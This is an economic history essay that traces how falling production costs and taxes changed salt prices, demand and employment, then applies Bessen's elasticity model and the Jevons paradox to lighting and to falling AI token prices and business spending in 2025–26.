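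English makers boiled their brine instead. At the springs in Cheshire and at Droitwich in Worcestershire, they used lead pans about a metre square over wood fires. According to a letter of 1605 reprinted in Calvert's *Salt and the Salt Industry*, the three Cheshire salt towns spent more than £5,200 a year on wood. By 1678 a Droitwich writer reported that all the wood within a reasonable distance would not supply the works for a quarter of a year.

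Salt makers switched to coal at Droitwich from about 1615 and at Nantwich in Cheshire by 1636. The fumes damaged their lead pans, so they replaced them with iron ones. Iron is also stiffer than lead, so they could build much larger pans, which used less fuel per ton of salt. The largest pans grew from about one square metre to a hundred by 1796.

In 1670 a man looking for coal near Northwich found rock salt. Miners were digging it by 1682, but water kept breaking into the mines and dissolving the pillars that held up the roof. The flooded mines filled with strong brine, which salt makers pumped out, and parts of Northwich sank into the holes.

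Carrying the coal cost nearly as much as digging it. In 1699 a ton cost 6 shillings at a Lancashire pit, 10 shillings at Northwich and almost 15 at Middlewich, five miles further on. Improvers wanted to make the River Weaver navigable as far as the salt towns, but rival salt makers and several thousand families who carried coal blocked the plan for decades. The river opened to boats in 1732, and a canal from the St Helens coalfield followed in 1757.

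Northwich and Winsford, in Cheshire, shipped 5,200 tons of white salt down the River Weaver in 1732 and 63,700 tons in 1789. The salt trade in Newcastle, where makers boiled sea water over cheap local coal, shrank from 13,700 tons in 1694 to 931 tons in 1789. By 1845, Cheshire salt brought by rail was cheaper than local salt in Lymington, an old salt town on the south coast.

Coal made up about half the cost of producing salt (Fells 1901, *The British Salt Trade in the Nineteenth Century*), so the amount of salt made per ton of coal is a good measure of progress.

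| Method | Tons of salt per ton of coal |
|---|---|
| Sea water in open pans, 1600s | about 0.15 |
| Cheshire brine in open pans, 1670s | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Test of an ordinary Cheshire pan, 1776 | 1.4 |
| The same pan after Christopher Chrysel rearranged it | 2.5 |
| Test of William Furnival's steam-heated pans, 1829 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary open pans, early 1900s | 2 |
| Triple-effect vacuum plant, early 1900s | 6 |

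The vacuum plant relied on the fact that a liquid boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure. A triple-effect plant has three closed vessels of brine in a row. Steam from an engine or boiler heats the first, steam from the first vessel's brine heats the second, and steam from the second heats the third. As the steam condenses in each heating chamber, it leaves a partial vacuum. The pressure drops from one vessel to the next, so the cooler steam from each vessel is still hot enough to boil the brine in the next. The plant uses the same heat three times, which fits the rise from 2 tons to 6.

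The figure of 6 comes from Calvert, who had bought the rights to a rival process and so had a reason to understate the vacuum plant's performance. At Stoke Prior in Worcestershire, the vacuum plant burned a fifth of the fuel that an open pan did, which would suggest about 10 tons. The saving in labour was larger. In the 1950s, four men at a Stoke Prior open pan made 42 tons of fine salt a week, while twenty men at the vacuum plant made 2,500 tons, about twelve times as much per man.

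### The tax on salt

Parliament introduced the English salt tax in the 1690s as a temporary measure and had raised it to 15 shillings a bushel by 1805. Calcraft told the Commons that anyone who bought £100 worth of salt had to pay another £3,000 in tax. His figures are consistent with the tax rate and the price of salt. At forty bushels to the ton, the tax was £30 a ton, and Calvert says the Cheshire makers charged 20 shillings (£1) a ton before a price war in the 1820s.

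The Chancellor opposed Calcraft's motion because he wanted the money to pay down the national debt, but the government soon gave way. It cut the tax to 2 shillings a bushel in 1823 and abolished it in 1825. By 1839 a ton of salt cost 14 to 16 shillings, compared with about £31 including tax in 1822, a fall of more than 97 percent that came almost entirely from the repeal. If salt had cost nothing to make in 1822 but the tax had stayed, the price would have been only about 3 percent lower. Cheaper production lowers the price buyers pay only if taxes and sellers' market power don't keep it high.

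Sales rose at once. An MP reported in another Hansard debate, in 1824, that the tax of 2 shillings a bushel had raised £360,000 in a year. That implies sales of 3.6 million bushels, compared with about 2 million when the tax was 15 shillings. Some of the increase was probably salt that people had previously smuggled. One speaker in 1822 remembered men loading a ship at Liverpool and walking off with salt hidden in their breeches.

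Salt attracted tax collectors because people had to buy it. In 1633 Baron Wentworth, the king's deputy in Ireland, proposed a salt monopoly there, arguing that salt "must be had whether they will or no". He was relying on inelastic demand, as defined earlier. A ruler also needed to control the sources of salt, and Howes shows how much this control varied. In the 1260s Charles of Anjou made almost as much money from the salt of Provence as from all his other income combined. The kings of Castile never got more than about 6 percent of their revenue from salt, because Spain had so many salt springs and so much sunny coast that smugglers could always find another source.

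The most notorious salt tax was the French *gabelle*. In the 1340s the king, short of money for his war with England, seized the country's salt and had officials sell it from royal granaries at inflated prices. In the provinces around Paris, people eventually had to buy a minimum amount for themselves and their animals, which made the tax much like a charge per head. Much of the south paid a lower rate and Brittany paid nothing. When the king tried to even out the rates in the 1540s, the south-west revolted. The French government also banned trade in salt between districts. In 1822 the Chancellor thought this harsh enforcement had hurt the French more than the rate itself. The Revolution abolished the *gabelle* in 1790, though Napoleon brought back a salt tax in 1806.

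### The Bengal monopoly

The East India Company, a British trading company that by then ruled Bengal, took over salt production there in 1772. *Environmental Changes, the Emergence of a Fuel Market, and the Working Conditions* (Kanda 2010) describes how the monopoly worked. In 1780 the Company banned private salt making and private imports. From 1788 it fixed the yearly supply at about 3 million maunds (about 110,000 tons) and auctioned it in Calcutta, so merchants had to bid against one another for a limited supply. Salt became the Company's second-largest source of revenue. To keep out cheaper salt from the west, the Company also ran a customs line across India, which in places was a high thorn hedge.

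Bengal was a bad place to make salt because the air is humid and the great rivers dilute the sea. Workers collected sand and soil that the tide had soaked, washed the salt out, and boiled the weak brine over grass, straw or wood. Kanda estimates that about 60,000 people made salt for the Company. Some of them worked in the Sundarbans, a tidal forest. In one district there, Raymangal, the Company lost 439 workers in the 1788–89 season. Tigers killed 309 of them and disease killed 115.

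Few people took this work by choice. In 1792 testimony quoted in Environmental History Now's *Extracting Empire* (2022), one salt contractor asked "who will voluntarily sacrifice his life by becoming a labourer" there. Contractors pressed men into service, and if a worker ran away they might take a relative or neighbour instead. The Company answered its critics that salt makers were better off than local farmers because they earned extra income on top of their crops. Some of those critics were British merchants who wanted to sell their own salt in Bengal, so neither side was neutral.

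In an interview with Rajagopalan, *Anton Howes on Trade, Innovation, and the Forgotten History of Salt*, Howes argues that Britain's great wrong was to keep Bengal's salt industry alive, whereas many historians blame Britain for destroying it. He puts the death rate among the industry's workers at about 6 percent a year. He says salt from drier parts of India would have ended this work decades earlier if the East India Company had not restricted and taxed that salt to protect its revenue.

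That rate may not hold for the whole industry. Six percent of 60,000 workers would be 3,600 deaths a year, more than eight times the number in Raymangal, one of the most dangerous districts. Some officials also suspected that a few of the men reported as eaten had escaped.

Kanda also finds that Bengali buyers liked the fine white boiled salt and paid less for the muddy, sun-dried kind from further south, so free trade within India might not have closed the boiling houses quickly. The salt makers' costs were also rising because farmers were clearing the grassland that supplied their fuel. But when the monopoly ended in 1863, Cheshire salt, which was also white and boiled, took almost the whole market in eastern India. Howes's main point still holds, because the local industry could not have lasted so long without restrictions on imports.

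Ending the monopoly did not end the tax. Gandhi led his famous march to the sea in protest against it in 1930.

### Price wars in Cheshire

The repeal of the English salt tax brought new firms into Cheshire, and they soon built more pans than the trade needed. For the next sixty years, the owners alternated between agreeing to keep prices up and trying to ruin each other.

William Furnival, who invented the steam-heated pans in the table, suffered most. He offered to install his equipment in the existing works at his own expense in return for a third of the savings. By his account the owners laughed at him, so he built his own works, which could make 130,000 tons a year. They then sold their salt below cost until his backers gave up, and he ended up in a debtors' prison. Calvert relies on Furnival's own petition, so the story is one-sided. But in an 1829 circular the owners admitted losing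 more than £282,000 in four and a half years of price cutting.

Open pans stayed in use for a remarkably long time. In the table above, the ordinary pans of the early 1900s made less salt per ton of coal than Chrysel's pan had in 1776. The comparison is a little unfair, because inventors run their trials carefully and some grades of salt need more fuel than others. Salt makers were also slow to adopt vacuum evaporation. Sugar refiners were using a vacuum plant by 1813, and an inventor patented a multiple-effect version for salt in 1839, but the first vacuum plant to make salt started up in the United States in 1887. Cheshire got its first in 1901.

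Calvert blames greedy and stubborn owners, who would rather crush an inventor than copy him. Gittins thinks a more likely reason is that the industry had so many idle pans that hardly anyone could expect a return on an expensive new plant. Hard scale on the heating tubes was a problem, but an inventor had patented a chemical treatment for the brine in 1801. Early vacuum plants also made only fine salt, and many customers wanted coarse grains. Britain still had 18 open-pan works in 1945.

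During the price wars, buyers paid less for salt than it cost to make. In 1881 common salt sold for 4 shillings a ton.

### The Salt Union

In 1888 more than sixty firms, which made about 90 percent of Britain's salt, merged into one company, the Salt Union. It promised in its prospectus to end "reckless competition", and at first it did. Fells gives the average price of exported salt as 11 shillings a ton in 1888 and 17 shillings and 11 pence in 1890, a rise of 63 percent. Export tonnage fell by 19 percent, so foreign buyers paid about a third more in total for less salt.

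The high price drew in new producers, who opened works in Durham, Staffordshire and Antrim as well as in Cheshire itself. German output of rock salt rose from 415,000 tons in 1888 to 667,000 in 1891, and according to German official statistics the Salt Union was one of the main reasons for the growth in exports. The Union's directors fell out over prices in 1891, and those who stayed announced that they would lower prices where necessary.

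The Union had also paid far too much for its works. Calvert reports that it paid £600,000 for one property that its own representative had valued at £400,000. Between 1896 and 1914 its ordinary shareholders received only one dividend, of half a percent.

The Salt Union kept export prices high for about three years, while governments had kept salt expensive for centuries. The East India Company could ban rival producers and put guards on the roads. The Union had no such power, and because salt lies under much of the world, anyone with a brine well and some pans could undercut it. Similarly, whether AI companies can keep their savings depends on how easily others can offer output of equal quality.

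### American salt in 2025

MacGregor's *Salt*, a US Geological Survey summary from February 2026, puts American production in 2025 at about 40 million metric tons. Twenty-five companies produced this salt with around 4,000 workers, or about 10,000 tons per worker. In Bengal, by Kanda's figures, a salt maker produced less than two tons in a season.

The comparison exaggerates the progress in making table salt, because most American salt never goes near a pan. About 44 percent stays dissolved in brine, which companies sell mainly to chemical plants, and another 38 percent is rock salt, much of it for icy roads. The price depends on how much work the producer has done:

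| Type of salt, US, 2025 | Dollars per metric ton |
|---|---|
| In brine | 11 |
| Rock salt | 54 |
| Solar salt | 150 |
| Vacuum and open pan salt | 260 |

Salt from a vacuum pan costs about 24 times as much as the same weight of salt in brine, so a buyer of white salt pays mostly for drying, cleaning and packing. The price of vacuum-pan salt rose by 28 percent between 2021 and 2025, while prices in general rose by about a fifth.

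Even so, a pound of vacuum salt costs about 12 cents at the plant, which a worker on $30 an hour earns in 14 seconds. In 1822 an English labourer had to work more than two hours to buy a pound, mostly to cover the tax.

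## How much people buy when a good becomes cheap

When England cut its salt tax in 1823, the price of a bushel, tax included, fell from about 15.5 shillings to about 2.5, and taxed sales rose by about 80 percent. Those figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.3, and the true elasticity was probably lower, because the earlier sales figures left out smuggled salt. People spent about 70 percent less on salt after the cut. Cotton cloth also became far cheaper in the nineteenth century, but Americans bought so much more of it that the mills kept hiring.

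### From output per worker to jobs

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, explains the difference with the model introduced earlier, in which competing mills charge p = w/A for a yard of cloth, the hourly wage divided by the yards a worker makes in an hour. If L is the hours of work in the textile industry, output is

q = A × L

Buyers want a quantity D(p) that depends on the price. The mills make what buyers want, so D(p) = A × L, and

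L = D(p) / A

A better loom raises A, which increases the bottom of this fraction because each yard needs less work. It also lowers the price, so people buy more cloth and the top increases too. For each one percent rise in A, employment changes by ε − 1 percent, as given earlier, where ε is the elasticity of demand.

For bigger changes, the percentages compound. If the elasticity ε stays constant, doubling output per worker halves the price and multiplies sales by 2^ε and employment by 2^(ε − 1).

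| Elasticity | Sales after productivity doubles | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as high | doubles |
| 1 | 2 times as high | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | falls 29% |
| 0.3 (English salt, 1820s) | 1.23 times as high | falls 38% |

In the model, the wage bill also equals what buyers spend on cloth. The price p is w/A, so multiplying both sides of L = D(p)/A by the wage w gives wL = p × D(p). At a fixed wage, the mills therefore add workers only if total spending on cloth rises.

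In this model, the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and productivity growth affects only how quickly. When demand is elastic, faster technical progress speeds up hiring, but it also brings the price down sooner to the level where demand stops responding.

### Why the elasticity falls

Bessen's explanation starts from an observation by the French engineer Jules Dupuit in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start using it instead of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Each use has its own value, and people buy a good for every use that is worth more to them than the price.

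Suppose a household could use 100 yards of cloth, and the value of each yard falls evenly from $10 for the most useful to nothing for the least. At $9 a yard the household buys 10 yards and spends $90. At $5 it buys 50 yards and spends $250. At $1 it buys 90 yards and spends $90 again. The elasticity of demand at price p is p / (10 − p), which is 9 at $9, 1 at $5 and about 0.1 at $1. If the wage stays fixed, employment in the mills follows spending, so it rises until the price reaches $5, then falls back to its starting level at $1.

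Bessen proves that the same is true when the values follow several other common patterns, including the bell curve. In each case, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. An industry whose price starts above that level and falls below it first gains jobs and then loses them.

This doesn't hold for every pattern of demand. If each halving of the price tripled the number of yards people wanted, however cheap cloth already was, spending would rise by half each time and the mills would keep hiring. Only data can show whether a good has that many low-value uses.

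### Cotton, steel and cars

Output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, and Bessen reports that consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Making that much more cloth would take more than three times as many hours of work. Some of the growth in consumption came from population, which rose about fourteenfold. If the hundredfold figure is a national total, cloth per person rose only about sevenfold, and much of the mills' hiring was due to population growth. To predict jobs, Bessen therefore estimates demand per person and multiplies by population, then adjusts for imports, output per hour and working hours.

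He fits the model to three industries and gets these elasticities, which he calls very rough:

| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The fitted curves explain at least 98 percent of the variation in demand per person, but this is only limited evidence that they are right, because output per worker and consumption both rose for a century and any flexible curve can closely fit two rising trends. Better evidence is that the predicted number of jobs rises and falls at about the right times in all three industries, even though car jobs peaked nearly a century after textile jobs. The predictions miss the Great Depression and the expansion of vehicle plants in the Second World War.

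The car estimate is the weakest. Bessen had no price series for a standard car, so he assumed that prices followed output per worker, and he counted vehicles without adjusting for quality. In steel, the assumed link between price and labour did not hold from 1974 to 1982, when energy and materials became much more expensive.

Trade is the main thing missing from the basic model. As American broadwoven mills shrank from over 300,000 production workers to 16,000, Americans kept buying clothes, including shirts that foreign workers had sewn from foreign cloth. American cloth statistics don't include that cloth. Because of trade, Bessen stops the demand estimates in 1995 for textiles and in 1982 for steel. In the model, productivity growing faster than demand accounts for 71 percent of the textile jobs and 80 percent of the steel jobs lost from 1950 to 2011, but only 35 percent of the textile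 jobs lost after 1995.

The model also assumes that the prices of close substitutes don't change much. That is reasonable for early cotton, because wool cost about five times as much per pound in Philadelphia in 1820 and got cheaper only slowly. It is less reasonable for steel after 1970, when aluminium began to replace it in cans and cars.

Finally, the model fails if a machine does every task, because employment is then zero however much people buy. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Most automation in those sixty years took over only some of a job's tasks.

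He also tested the idea on computers. Manufacturing had already had two centuries of falling prices, so demand for its products should be closer to saturation than demand for services. Bessen found that between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in the average manufacturing industry and gains of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. When he controlled for lasting differences between industries, the gap remained, but computer use was associated with job losses in both groups. The results are stronger evidence that demand matters than that computers created jobs.

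### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. He wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically would reduce consumption.

The argument has the same algebra as Bessen's, with coal in place of labour. Suppose an engine gets e units of work from a ton of coal. The coal for one unit of work costs 1/e of the price of a ton, and the coal burned equals the work done divided by e. If engines become one percent more efficient, the work gets one percent cheaper and customers want ε percent more of it, so coal use changes by ε − 1 percent. Coal use and, at a fixed coal price, total spending on coal for engines therefore rise only if the elasticity ε is above 1.

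When the elasticity is below 1, people use more of the cheaper service, but total fuel use still falls. If efficiency doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the engines do 41 percent more work and burn 29 percent less coal. If the work had stayed the same, the saving would have been 50 percent. Economists call this partial loss of the saving a *rebound*, and the case Jevons described *backfire*.

The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. People often invoke it whenever a good gets cheaper and its use grows, but almost everything sells more when it gets cheaper, as salt did in 1823. Coal use can also rise because of a growing population or higher incomes, and those increases are not part of the paradox.

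### Clothing in household budgets

The average American household spent 14 percent of its budget on clothing in 1901 and 4.2 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on apparel over the decades* (2006). The share was about a tenth in 1935–36 and a twentieth in 1996–97. By 2025 it was 2.5 percent, or $2,010 out of $81,905, according to the Bureau's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

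Americans spent more per person on clothes in 2003 than in 1901, after adjusting for inflation, even though clothing took a smaller share of their budgets. Dolfman and McSweeney (2006), in *100 Years of U.S. Consumer Spending*, put the average household's clothing bill in 1901 at $108 for 4.9 people, or about $22 each. They calculate that the average household budget of 2003 would have bought a little over $2,000 worth of goods at 1901 prices. Clothing took about $85 of that for about 2.5 people, or about $34 each.

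After adjusting for general inflation, Americans spent about 50% more per person on clothes in 2003 than in 1901, while their total spending per person rose about fivefold. Dolfman and McSweeney warn that the surveys changed whom they covered and what they counted over the century, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large.

The household figures can't separate the effect of cheaper clothes from that of higher incomes. Economists have long treated clothing as a necessity, on which people spend a shrinking share of their income as they get richer. Bessen objects that this can't explain the nineteenth century, when purchases of cotton cloth grew much faster than incomes. He adds that rapid growth in each of his three industries followed a particular invention: the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer process, which reached American steelmakers in 1856,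 and Henry Ford's assembly line, which started in 1913. That timing suggests falling prices mattered more than rising incomes, at least at first.

### Salt beyond the kitchen

When salt becomes cheap, people almost immediately stop wanting more of it in their food. The 2 million bushels taxed at the full English rate came to about 4.2 kilograms a year for each person in England and Wales. An American today who eats 9 grams of salt a day consumes about 3.3 kilograms a year.

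Americans nevertheless used 43 million metric tons of salt in 2025, or about 125 kilograms per person, according to the reported consumption figure in MacGregor's summary. The chemical industry accounted for about 42 percent of sales, mostly as brine, which it turns into chlorine and caustic soda. Road de-icing accounted for about 37 percent of consumption. The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be added together, but food processing is clearly one of the smaller uses.

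Dupuit's reasoning explains part of this. Scattering salt on an icy road is worthwhile at $54 a ton, the 2025 price of rock salt, but no English parish would have done it at £31 a ton in 1822. A low price was not enough, though, because road salting also needed cars and paved roads, and the modern chlorine industry needed cheap electricity to split brine. The inventors and road builders who supplied those things created uses for salt that had not existed at any price. Bessen allows for this possibility, but the model assumes a fixed list of uses, more of which become worthwhile as the price falls.

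New uses increased the tonnage of salt sold far more than its total value. American producers sold about $2.6 billion worth of salt in 2025, less than $8 per resident.

### Three centuries of light

In the 1990s the American economist William Nordhaus tried to measure the price of light, whatever its source. He used a light meter to measure the glow from 9 kilograms of burning wood and from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, by Tim Harford, converts the results into hours of work. Sixty hours spent gathering and chopping wood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. Sixty hours' pay bought ten days of continuous light from a carbon-filament bulb in 1900, ten years in 1990, and 52 years from the compact fluorescent bulbs of the early 1990s.

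Harford describes this as a 500,000-fold fall in the price of light, though strictly, this is the fall in the labour-time price. The real price fell about 3,000-fold in Britain between 1800 and 2000, according to Fouquet and Pearson (2012). *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* combines records of candle, gas, kerosene and electricity prices with estimates of how much light each kind of lamp gave. Its figures appear below in pounds of the year 2000, with light measured in lumen-hours (a candle gives off about 13 lumens). The last two columns are the price multiplied by the quantity.

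| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

Spending per person rose about sevenfold in the nineteenth century while the price fell by 97 percent. In the twentieth century the price fell by 99 percent and spending halved, even though incomes had risen fivefold.

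Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light was about 1.2 until the 1840s, reached 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below 1 around 1900 and has stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8 since. The early rise doesn't quite fit Bessen's model, in which elasticity only ever falls as the price falls. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that people with a single candle could do little more than finish their chores, and that gas and kerosene lamps let them work, study and go out after dark. Kerosene also reached poorer households that couldn't afford gas pipes.

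The estimates are less certain than the table. The calculations for the years around 1850 to 1870, close to the supposed peak, produced large negative responses to income, which Fouquet and Pearson could not explain and left out. The estimate of 1.2 for the late eighteenth century is also hard to square with the table, where use per person falls between 1750 and 1800 even though the price nearly halves. Incomes fell too, but not by enough to explain the drop in use. The totals are also uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson's earlier *Seven centuries of energy services* has light per person rising 6,500-fold after 1800, while the later figures imply almost 12,000-fold. Demand was clearly more responsive in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth, but the decade when responsiveness peaked is unknown.

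Other researchers think the elasticity has stayed close to 1. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate by Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of its income on light for 300 years. Tsao and his colleagues fitted one line through data from six continents. Light use varies so much in that data that a doubling or halving of the budget share barely shows. In the British figures, the share changes more than tenfold.

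In 2010 Tsao's group projected that efficient lighting could raise the world's use of light tenfold by 2030 and double the energy used for lighting. So far, American energy use for lighting has fallen as LEDs have spread. Homes and commercial buildings used about 524 terawatt-hours of electricity for lighting in 2010, according to LightNOW's *DOE Report Characterizes Lighting Market* (2012). By 2020 they used 244, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Publishes New Lighting Market Characterization for Baseline Year 2020* (2024), and LEDs had grown from 1 percent of installed lights to about 48 percent.

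The Department of Energy's *DOE Publishes 2015 Lighting Market Characterization* allows a rough estimate of how much more light people used as lighting became more efficient. Between 2010 and 2015, the average light from each watt rose by 31 percent, while total electricity for lighting fell from about 700 terawatt-hours to 641. Together these figures imply about 20 percent more light and an elasticity of at most 0.7, since some of the increase came from a growing population. The extra light offset a sizeable part of the electricity savings, but well short of all of them.

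Poorer households can respond differently to the same bulb. Fouquet and Pearson cite a study of poor rural homes in India in the 1990s that estimated a rebound of 50 to 200 percent. At the top of that range, a family that switched to a lamp using half as much power would have used more electricity than before, because it still had so many dark hours to light.

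## The price of AI output and the demand for it

Fouquet and Pearson could follow the price of light across 250 years because a lumen-hour is the same amount of light whether it comes from a candle or an LED. AI has no such unit. Companies sell it by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and a 2026 model can do far more with each token than a 2023 model could. "The price of AI" can mean any of three prices, one of which has been rising while the other two fell.

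### Tokens, answers and tasks

Developers who build on AI models pay per million tokens. Cached input, which is text the model has already read and the company has stored, costs the least, and output, the text the model writes, costs the most. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to dozens of companies' models, a new input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

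The *fixed-capability price* is the price of AI output of a given quality at each date. If the quality is a score of 75 percent on a science exam, for example, it is the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score. This measure is the closest match to Harley's price series for printing cloth.

Buyers who want the strongest model care about the cost of finishing a task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens used. Recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use many tokens. If the token price halves but the model writes six times as much, the task costs three times as much. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which used 218 million output tokens on one set of tests at maximum effort, almost three times as many as the median model. Each task cost about $10. At low effort, it used a tenth as many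 tokens.

### How fast prices are falling

The best-known estimate of how fast AI prices are falling comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2025 it traced how the lowest token price for matching certain scores had changed on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

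The steepest fall in Epoch's data is in the price of matching a later model, GPT-4o, on the same science questions. That price fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, or about 60-fold in seven months. The 900-fold annual rate assumes the same pace for a whole year. The slowest fall is on a programming test, where the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo went from $3.25 to $0.12 in eighteen months.

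In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the difference from Epoch's estimate to three things: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the earliest years, when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In science, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

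Over the same period, the cost of running the strongest models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figure. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year and concedes that the 2025 estimate ignored reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to models trained for the tests. It attributes the savings to small models trained to imitate large ones, software and chips that process each token more cheaply, and newer models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December another model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

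The newest estimate of this kind shows a slightly faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of a given score has fallen 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They estimate that the cost of scoring 75 percent on the science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers.

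Two other 2026 studies find far slower price declines because they don't follow the cheapest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability from benchmark scores to measure how the price of equal capability changed across all models on sale. That price fell about 40 percent a year per token between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of about 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in two months when new models arrived, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. The data were too thin to establish any fall in the price per completed task.

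Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers. The price of a token halved every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, but showed no steady fall among flagships, the most expensive tier. Defining the tiers by price is a problem, because a flagship whose price drops below $5 per million tokens then counts as mid-priced, so the flagship tier can hardly get cheap. Du's example of a mid-priced series begins with GPT-4 at $30, above that cutoff.

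The table converts these rates into what something that costs a dollar today would cost a year later.

| What the study prices | Source | $1 becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest token at a fixed score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.1 to 11 cents |
| Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | Roodman and Bye | 8 cents |
| Running a benchmark at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 10 to 20 cents |
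| Token, cheap models | Du | 53 cents |
| Token, all models, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 60 cents |
| Running a benchmark with the strongest model | Gundlach and colleagues | $3 to $18 |

Most of the disagreement comes from assuming different buyers. Someone who switches every few months to the cheapest model that is good enough sees prices fall roughly as in the second or third row. Someone who stays with one model sees much less of a decline, because Zhu finds that the posted price of a model already on sale fell only about 7 percent a year. A company that always wants the best model pays more each year, but gets better work.

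List prices also don't show what buyers end up paying. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October on two indexes that weight prices by actual use. One, from the data company Silicon Data, had fallen 54 percent since late May, to under $1 per million tokens. The other, from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and had fallen 48 percent since late February. Price cuts explain part of these declines, but customers had also moved to cheaper models, and agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) were using more cached tokens. Both of these shifts lower the indexes even if no seller changes a price.

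### Faster than cotton yarn

In Harley's figures, the cost of spinning the yarn for a piece of printing cloth fell almost thirteenfold in about 45 years. By Roodman and Bye's estimate, the price of AI output falls about that much in one year.

The whole price of the yarn, cotton included, fell by about 4.6 percent a year, halving in around 15 years. At Zhu's rate, which is much slower than other estimates for AI, the price of AI tokens halves in about 16 months. AI is getting cheaper many times faster than yarn did on any of the quality-adjusted measures. But the yarn series covers 45 years, while the AI series cover at most five and start when a capability first goes on sale, which is when prices drop fastest. An exam answer is also only an ingredient, like yarn. Someone still has to find the right question, check the answer and use it, and that work may not have become much cheaper.

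### Spending in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, buyers seemed to respond to cheaper tokens by spending more. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but AI costs keep climbing anyway* (Rogelberg 2026) reports an estimate from the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450 percent, which implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz 2026) reports that token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold on Ramp's panel of businesses.

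Some of the evidence from that time is weaker than it looked. Rogelberg also cites Silicon Data's index as showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok calling this the "Jevons paradox in action". But Phillips describes the same index as an average price per token. If Phillips is right, buyers were paying twice as much for the average token, presumably because they had moved to stronger models, and the index doesn't show how total spending changed.

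Business spending on tokens then went flat in August and September while use kept growing, according to Ramp's data. OpenRouter's own figures show that paid tokens rose 52-fold from early January to late November, spending rose 8.4-fold and the average price fell 84 percent, but spending has lagged behind use since early October. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39 percent and spending did not grow (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). In Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

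On OpenRouter, the price of tokens fell 28 percent, people bought 39 percent more of them, and spending stayed flat. That gives an elasticity of 1, if the lower price was the only thing that changed. In *Chart of the Day*, the investor Paul Kedrosky (2026) took OpenRouter's numbers to mean that elasticity is heading for zero. That can't be right for these figures, because with an elasticity of zero people would have bought the same number of tokens and spent 28 percent less.

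### Why growth in use is not an elasticity

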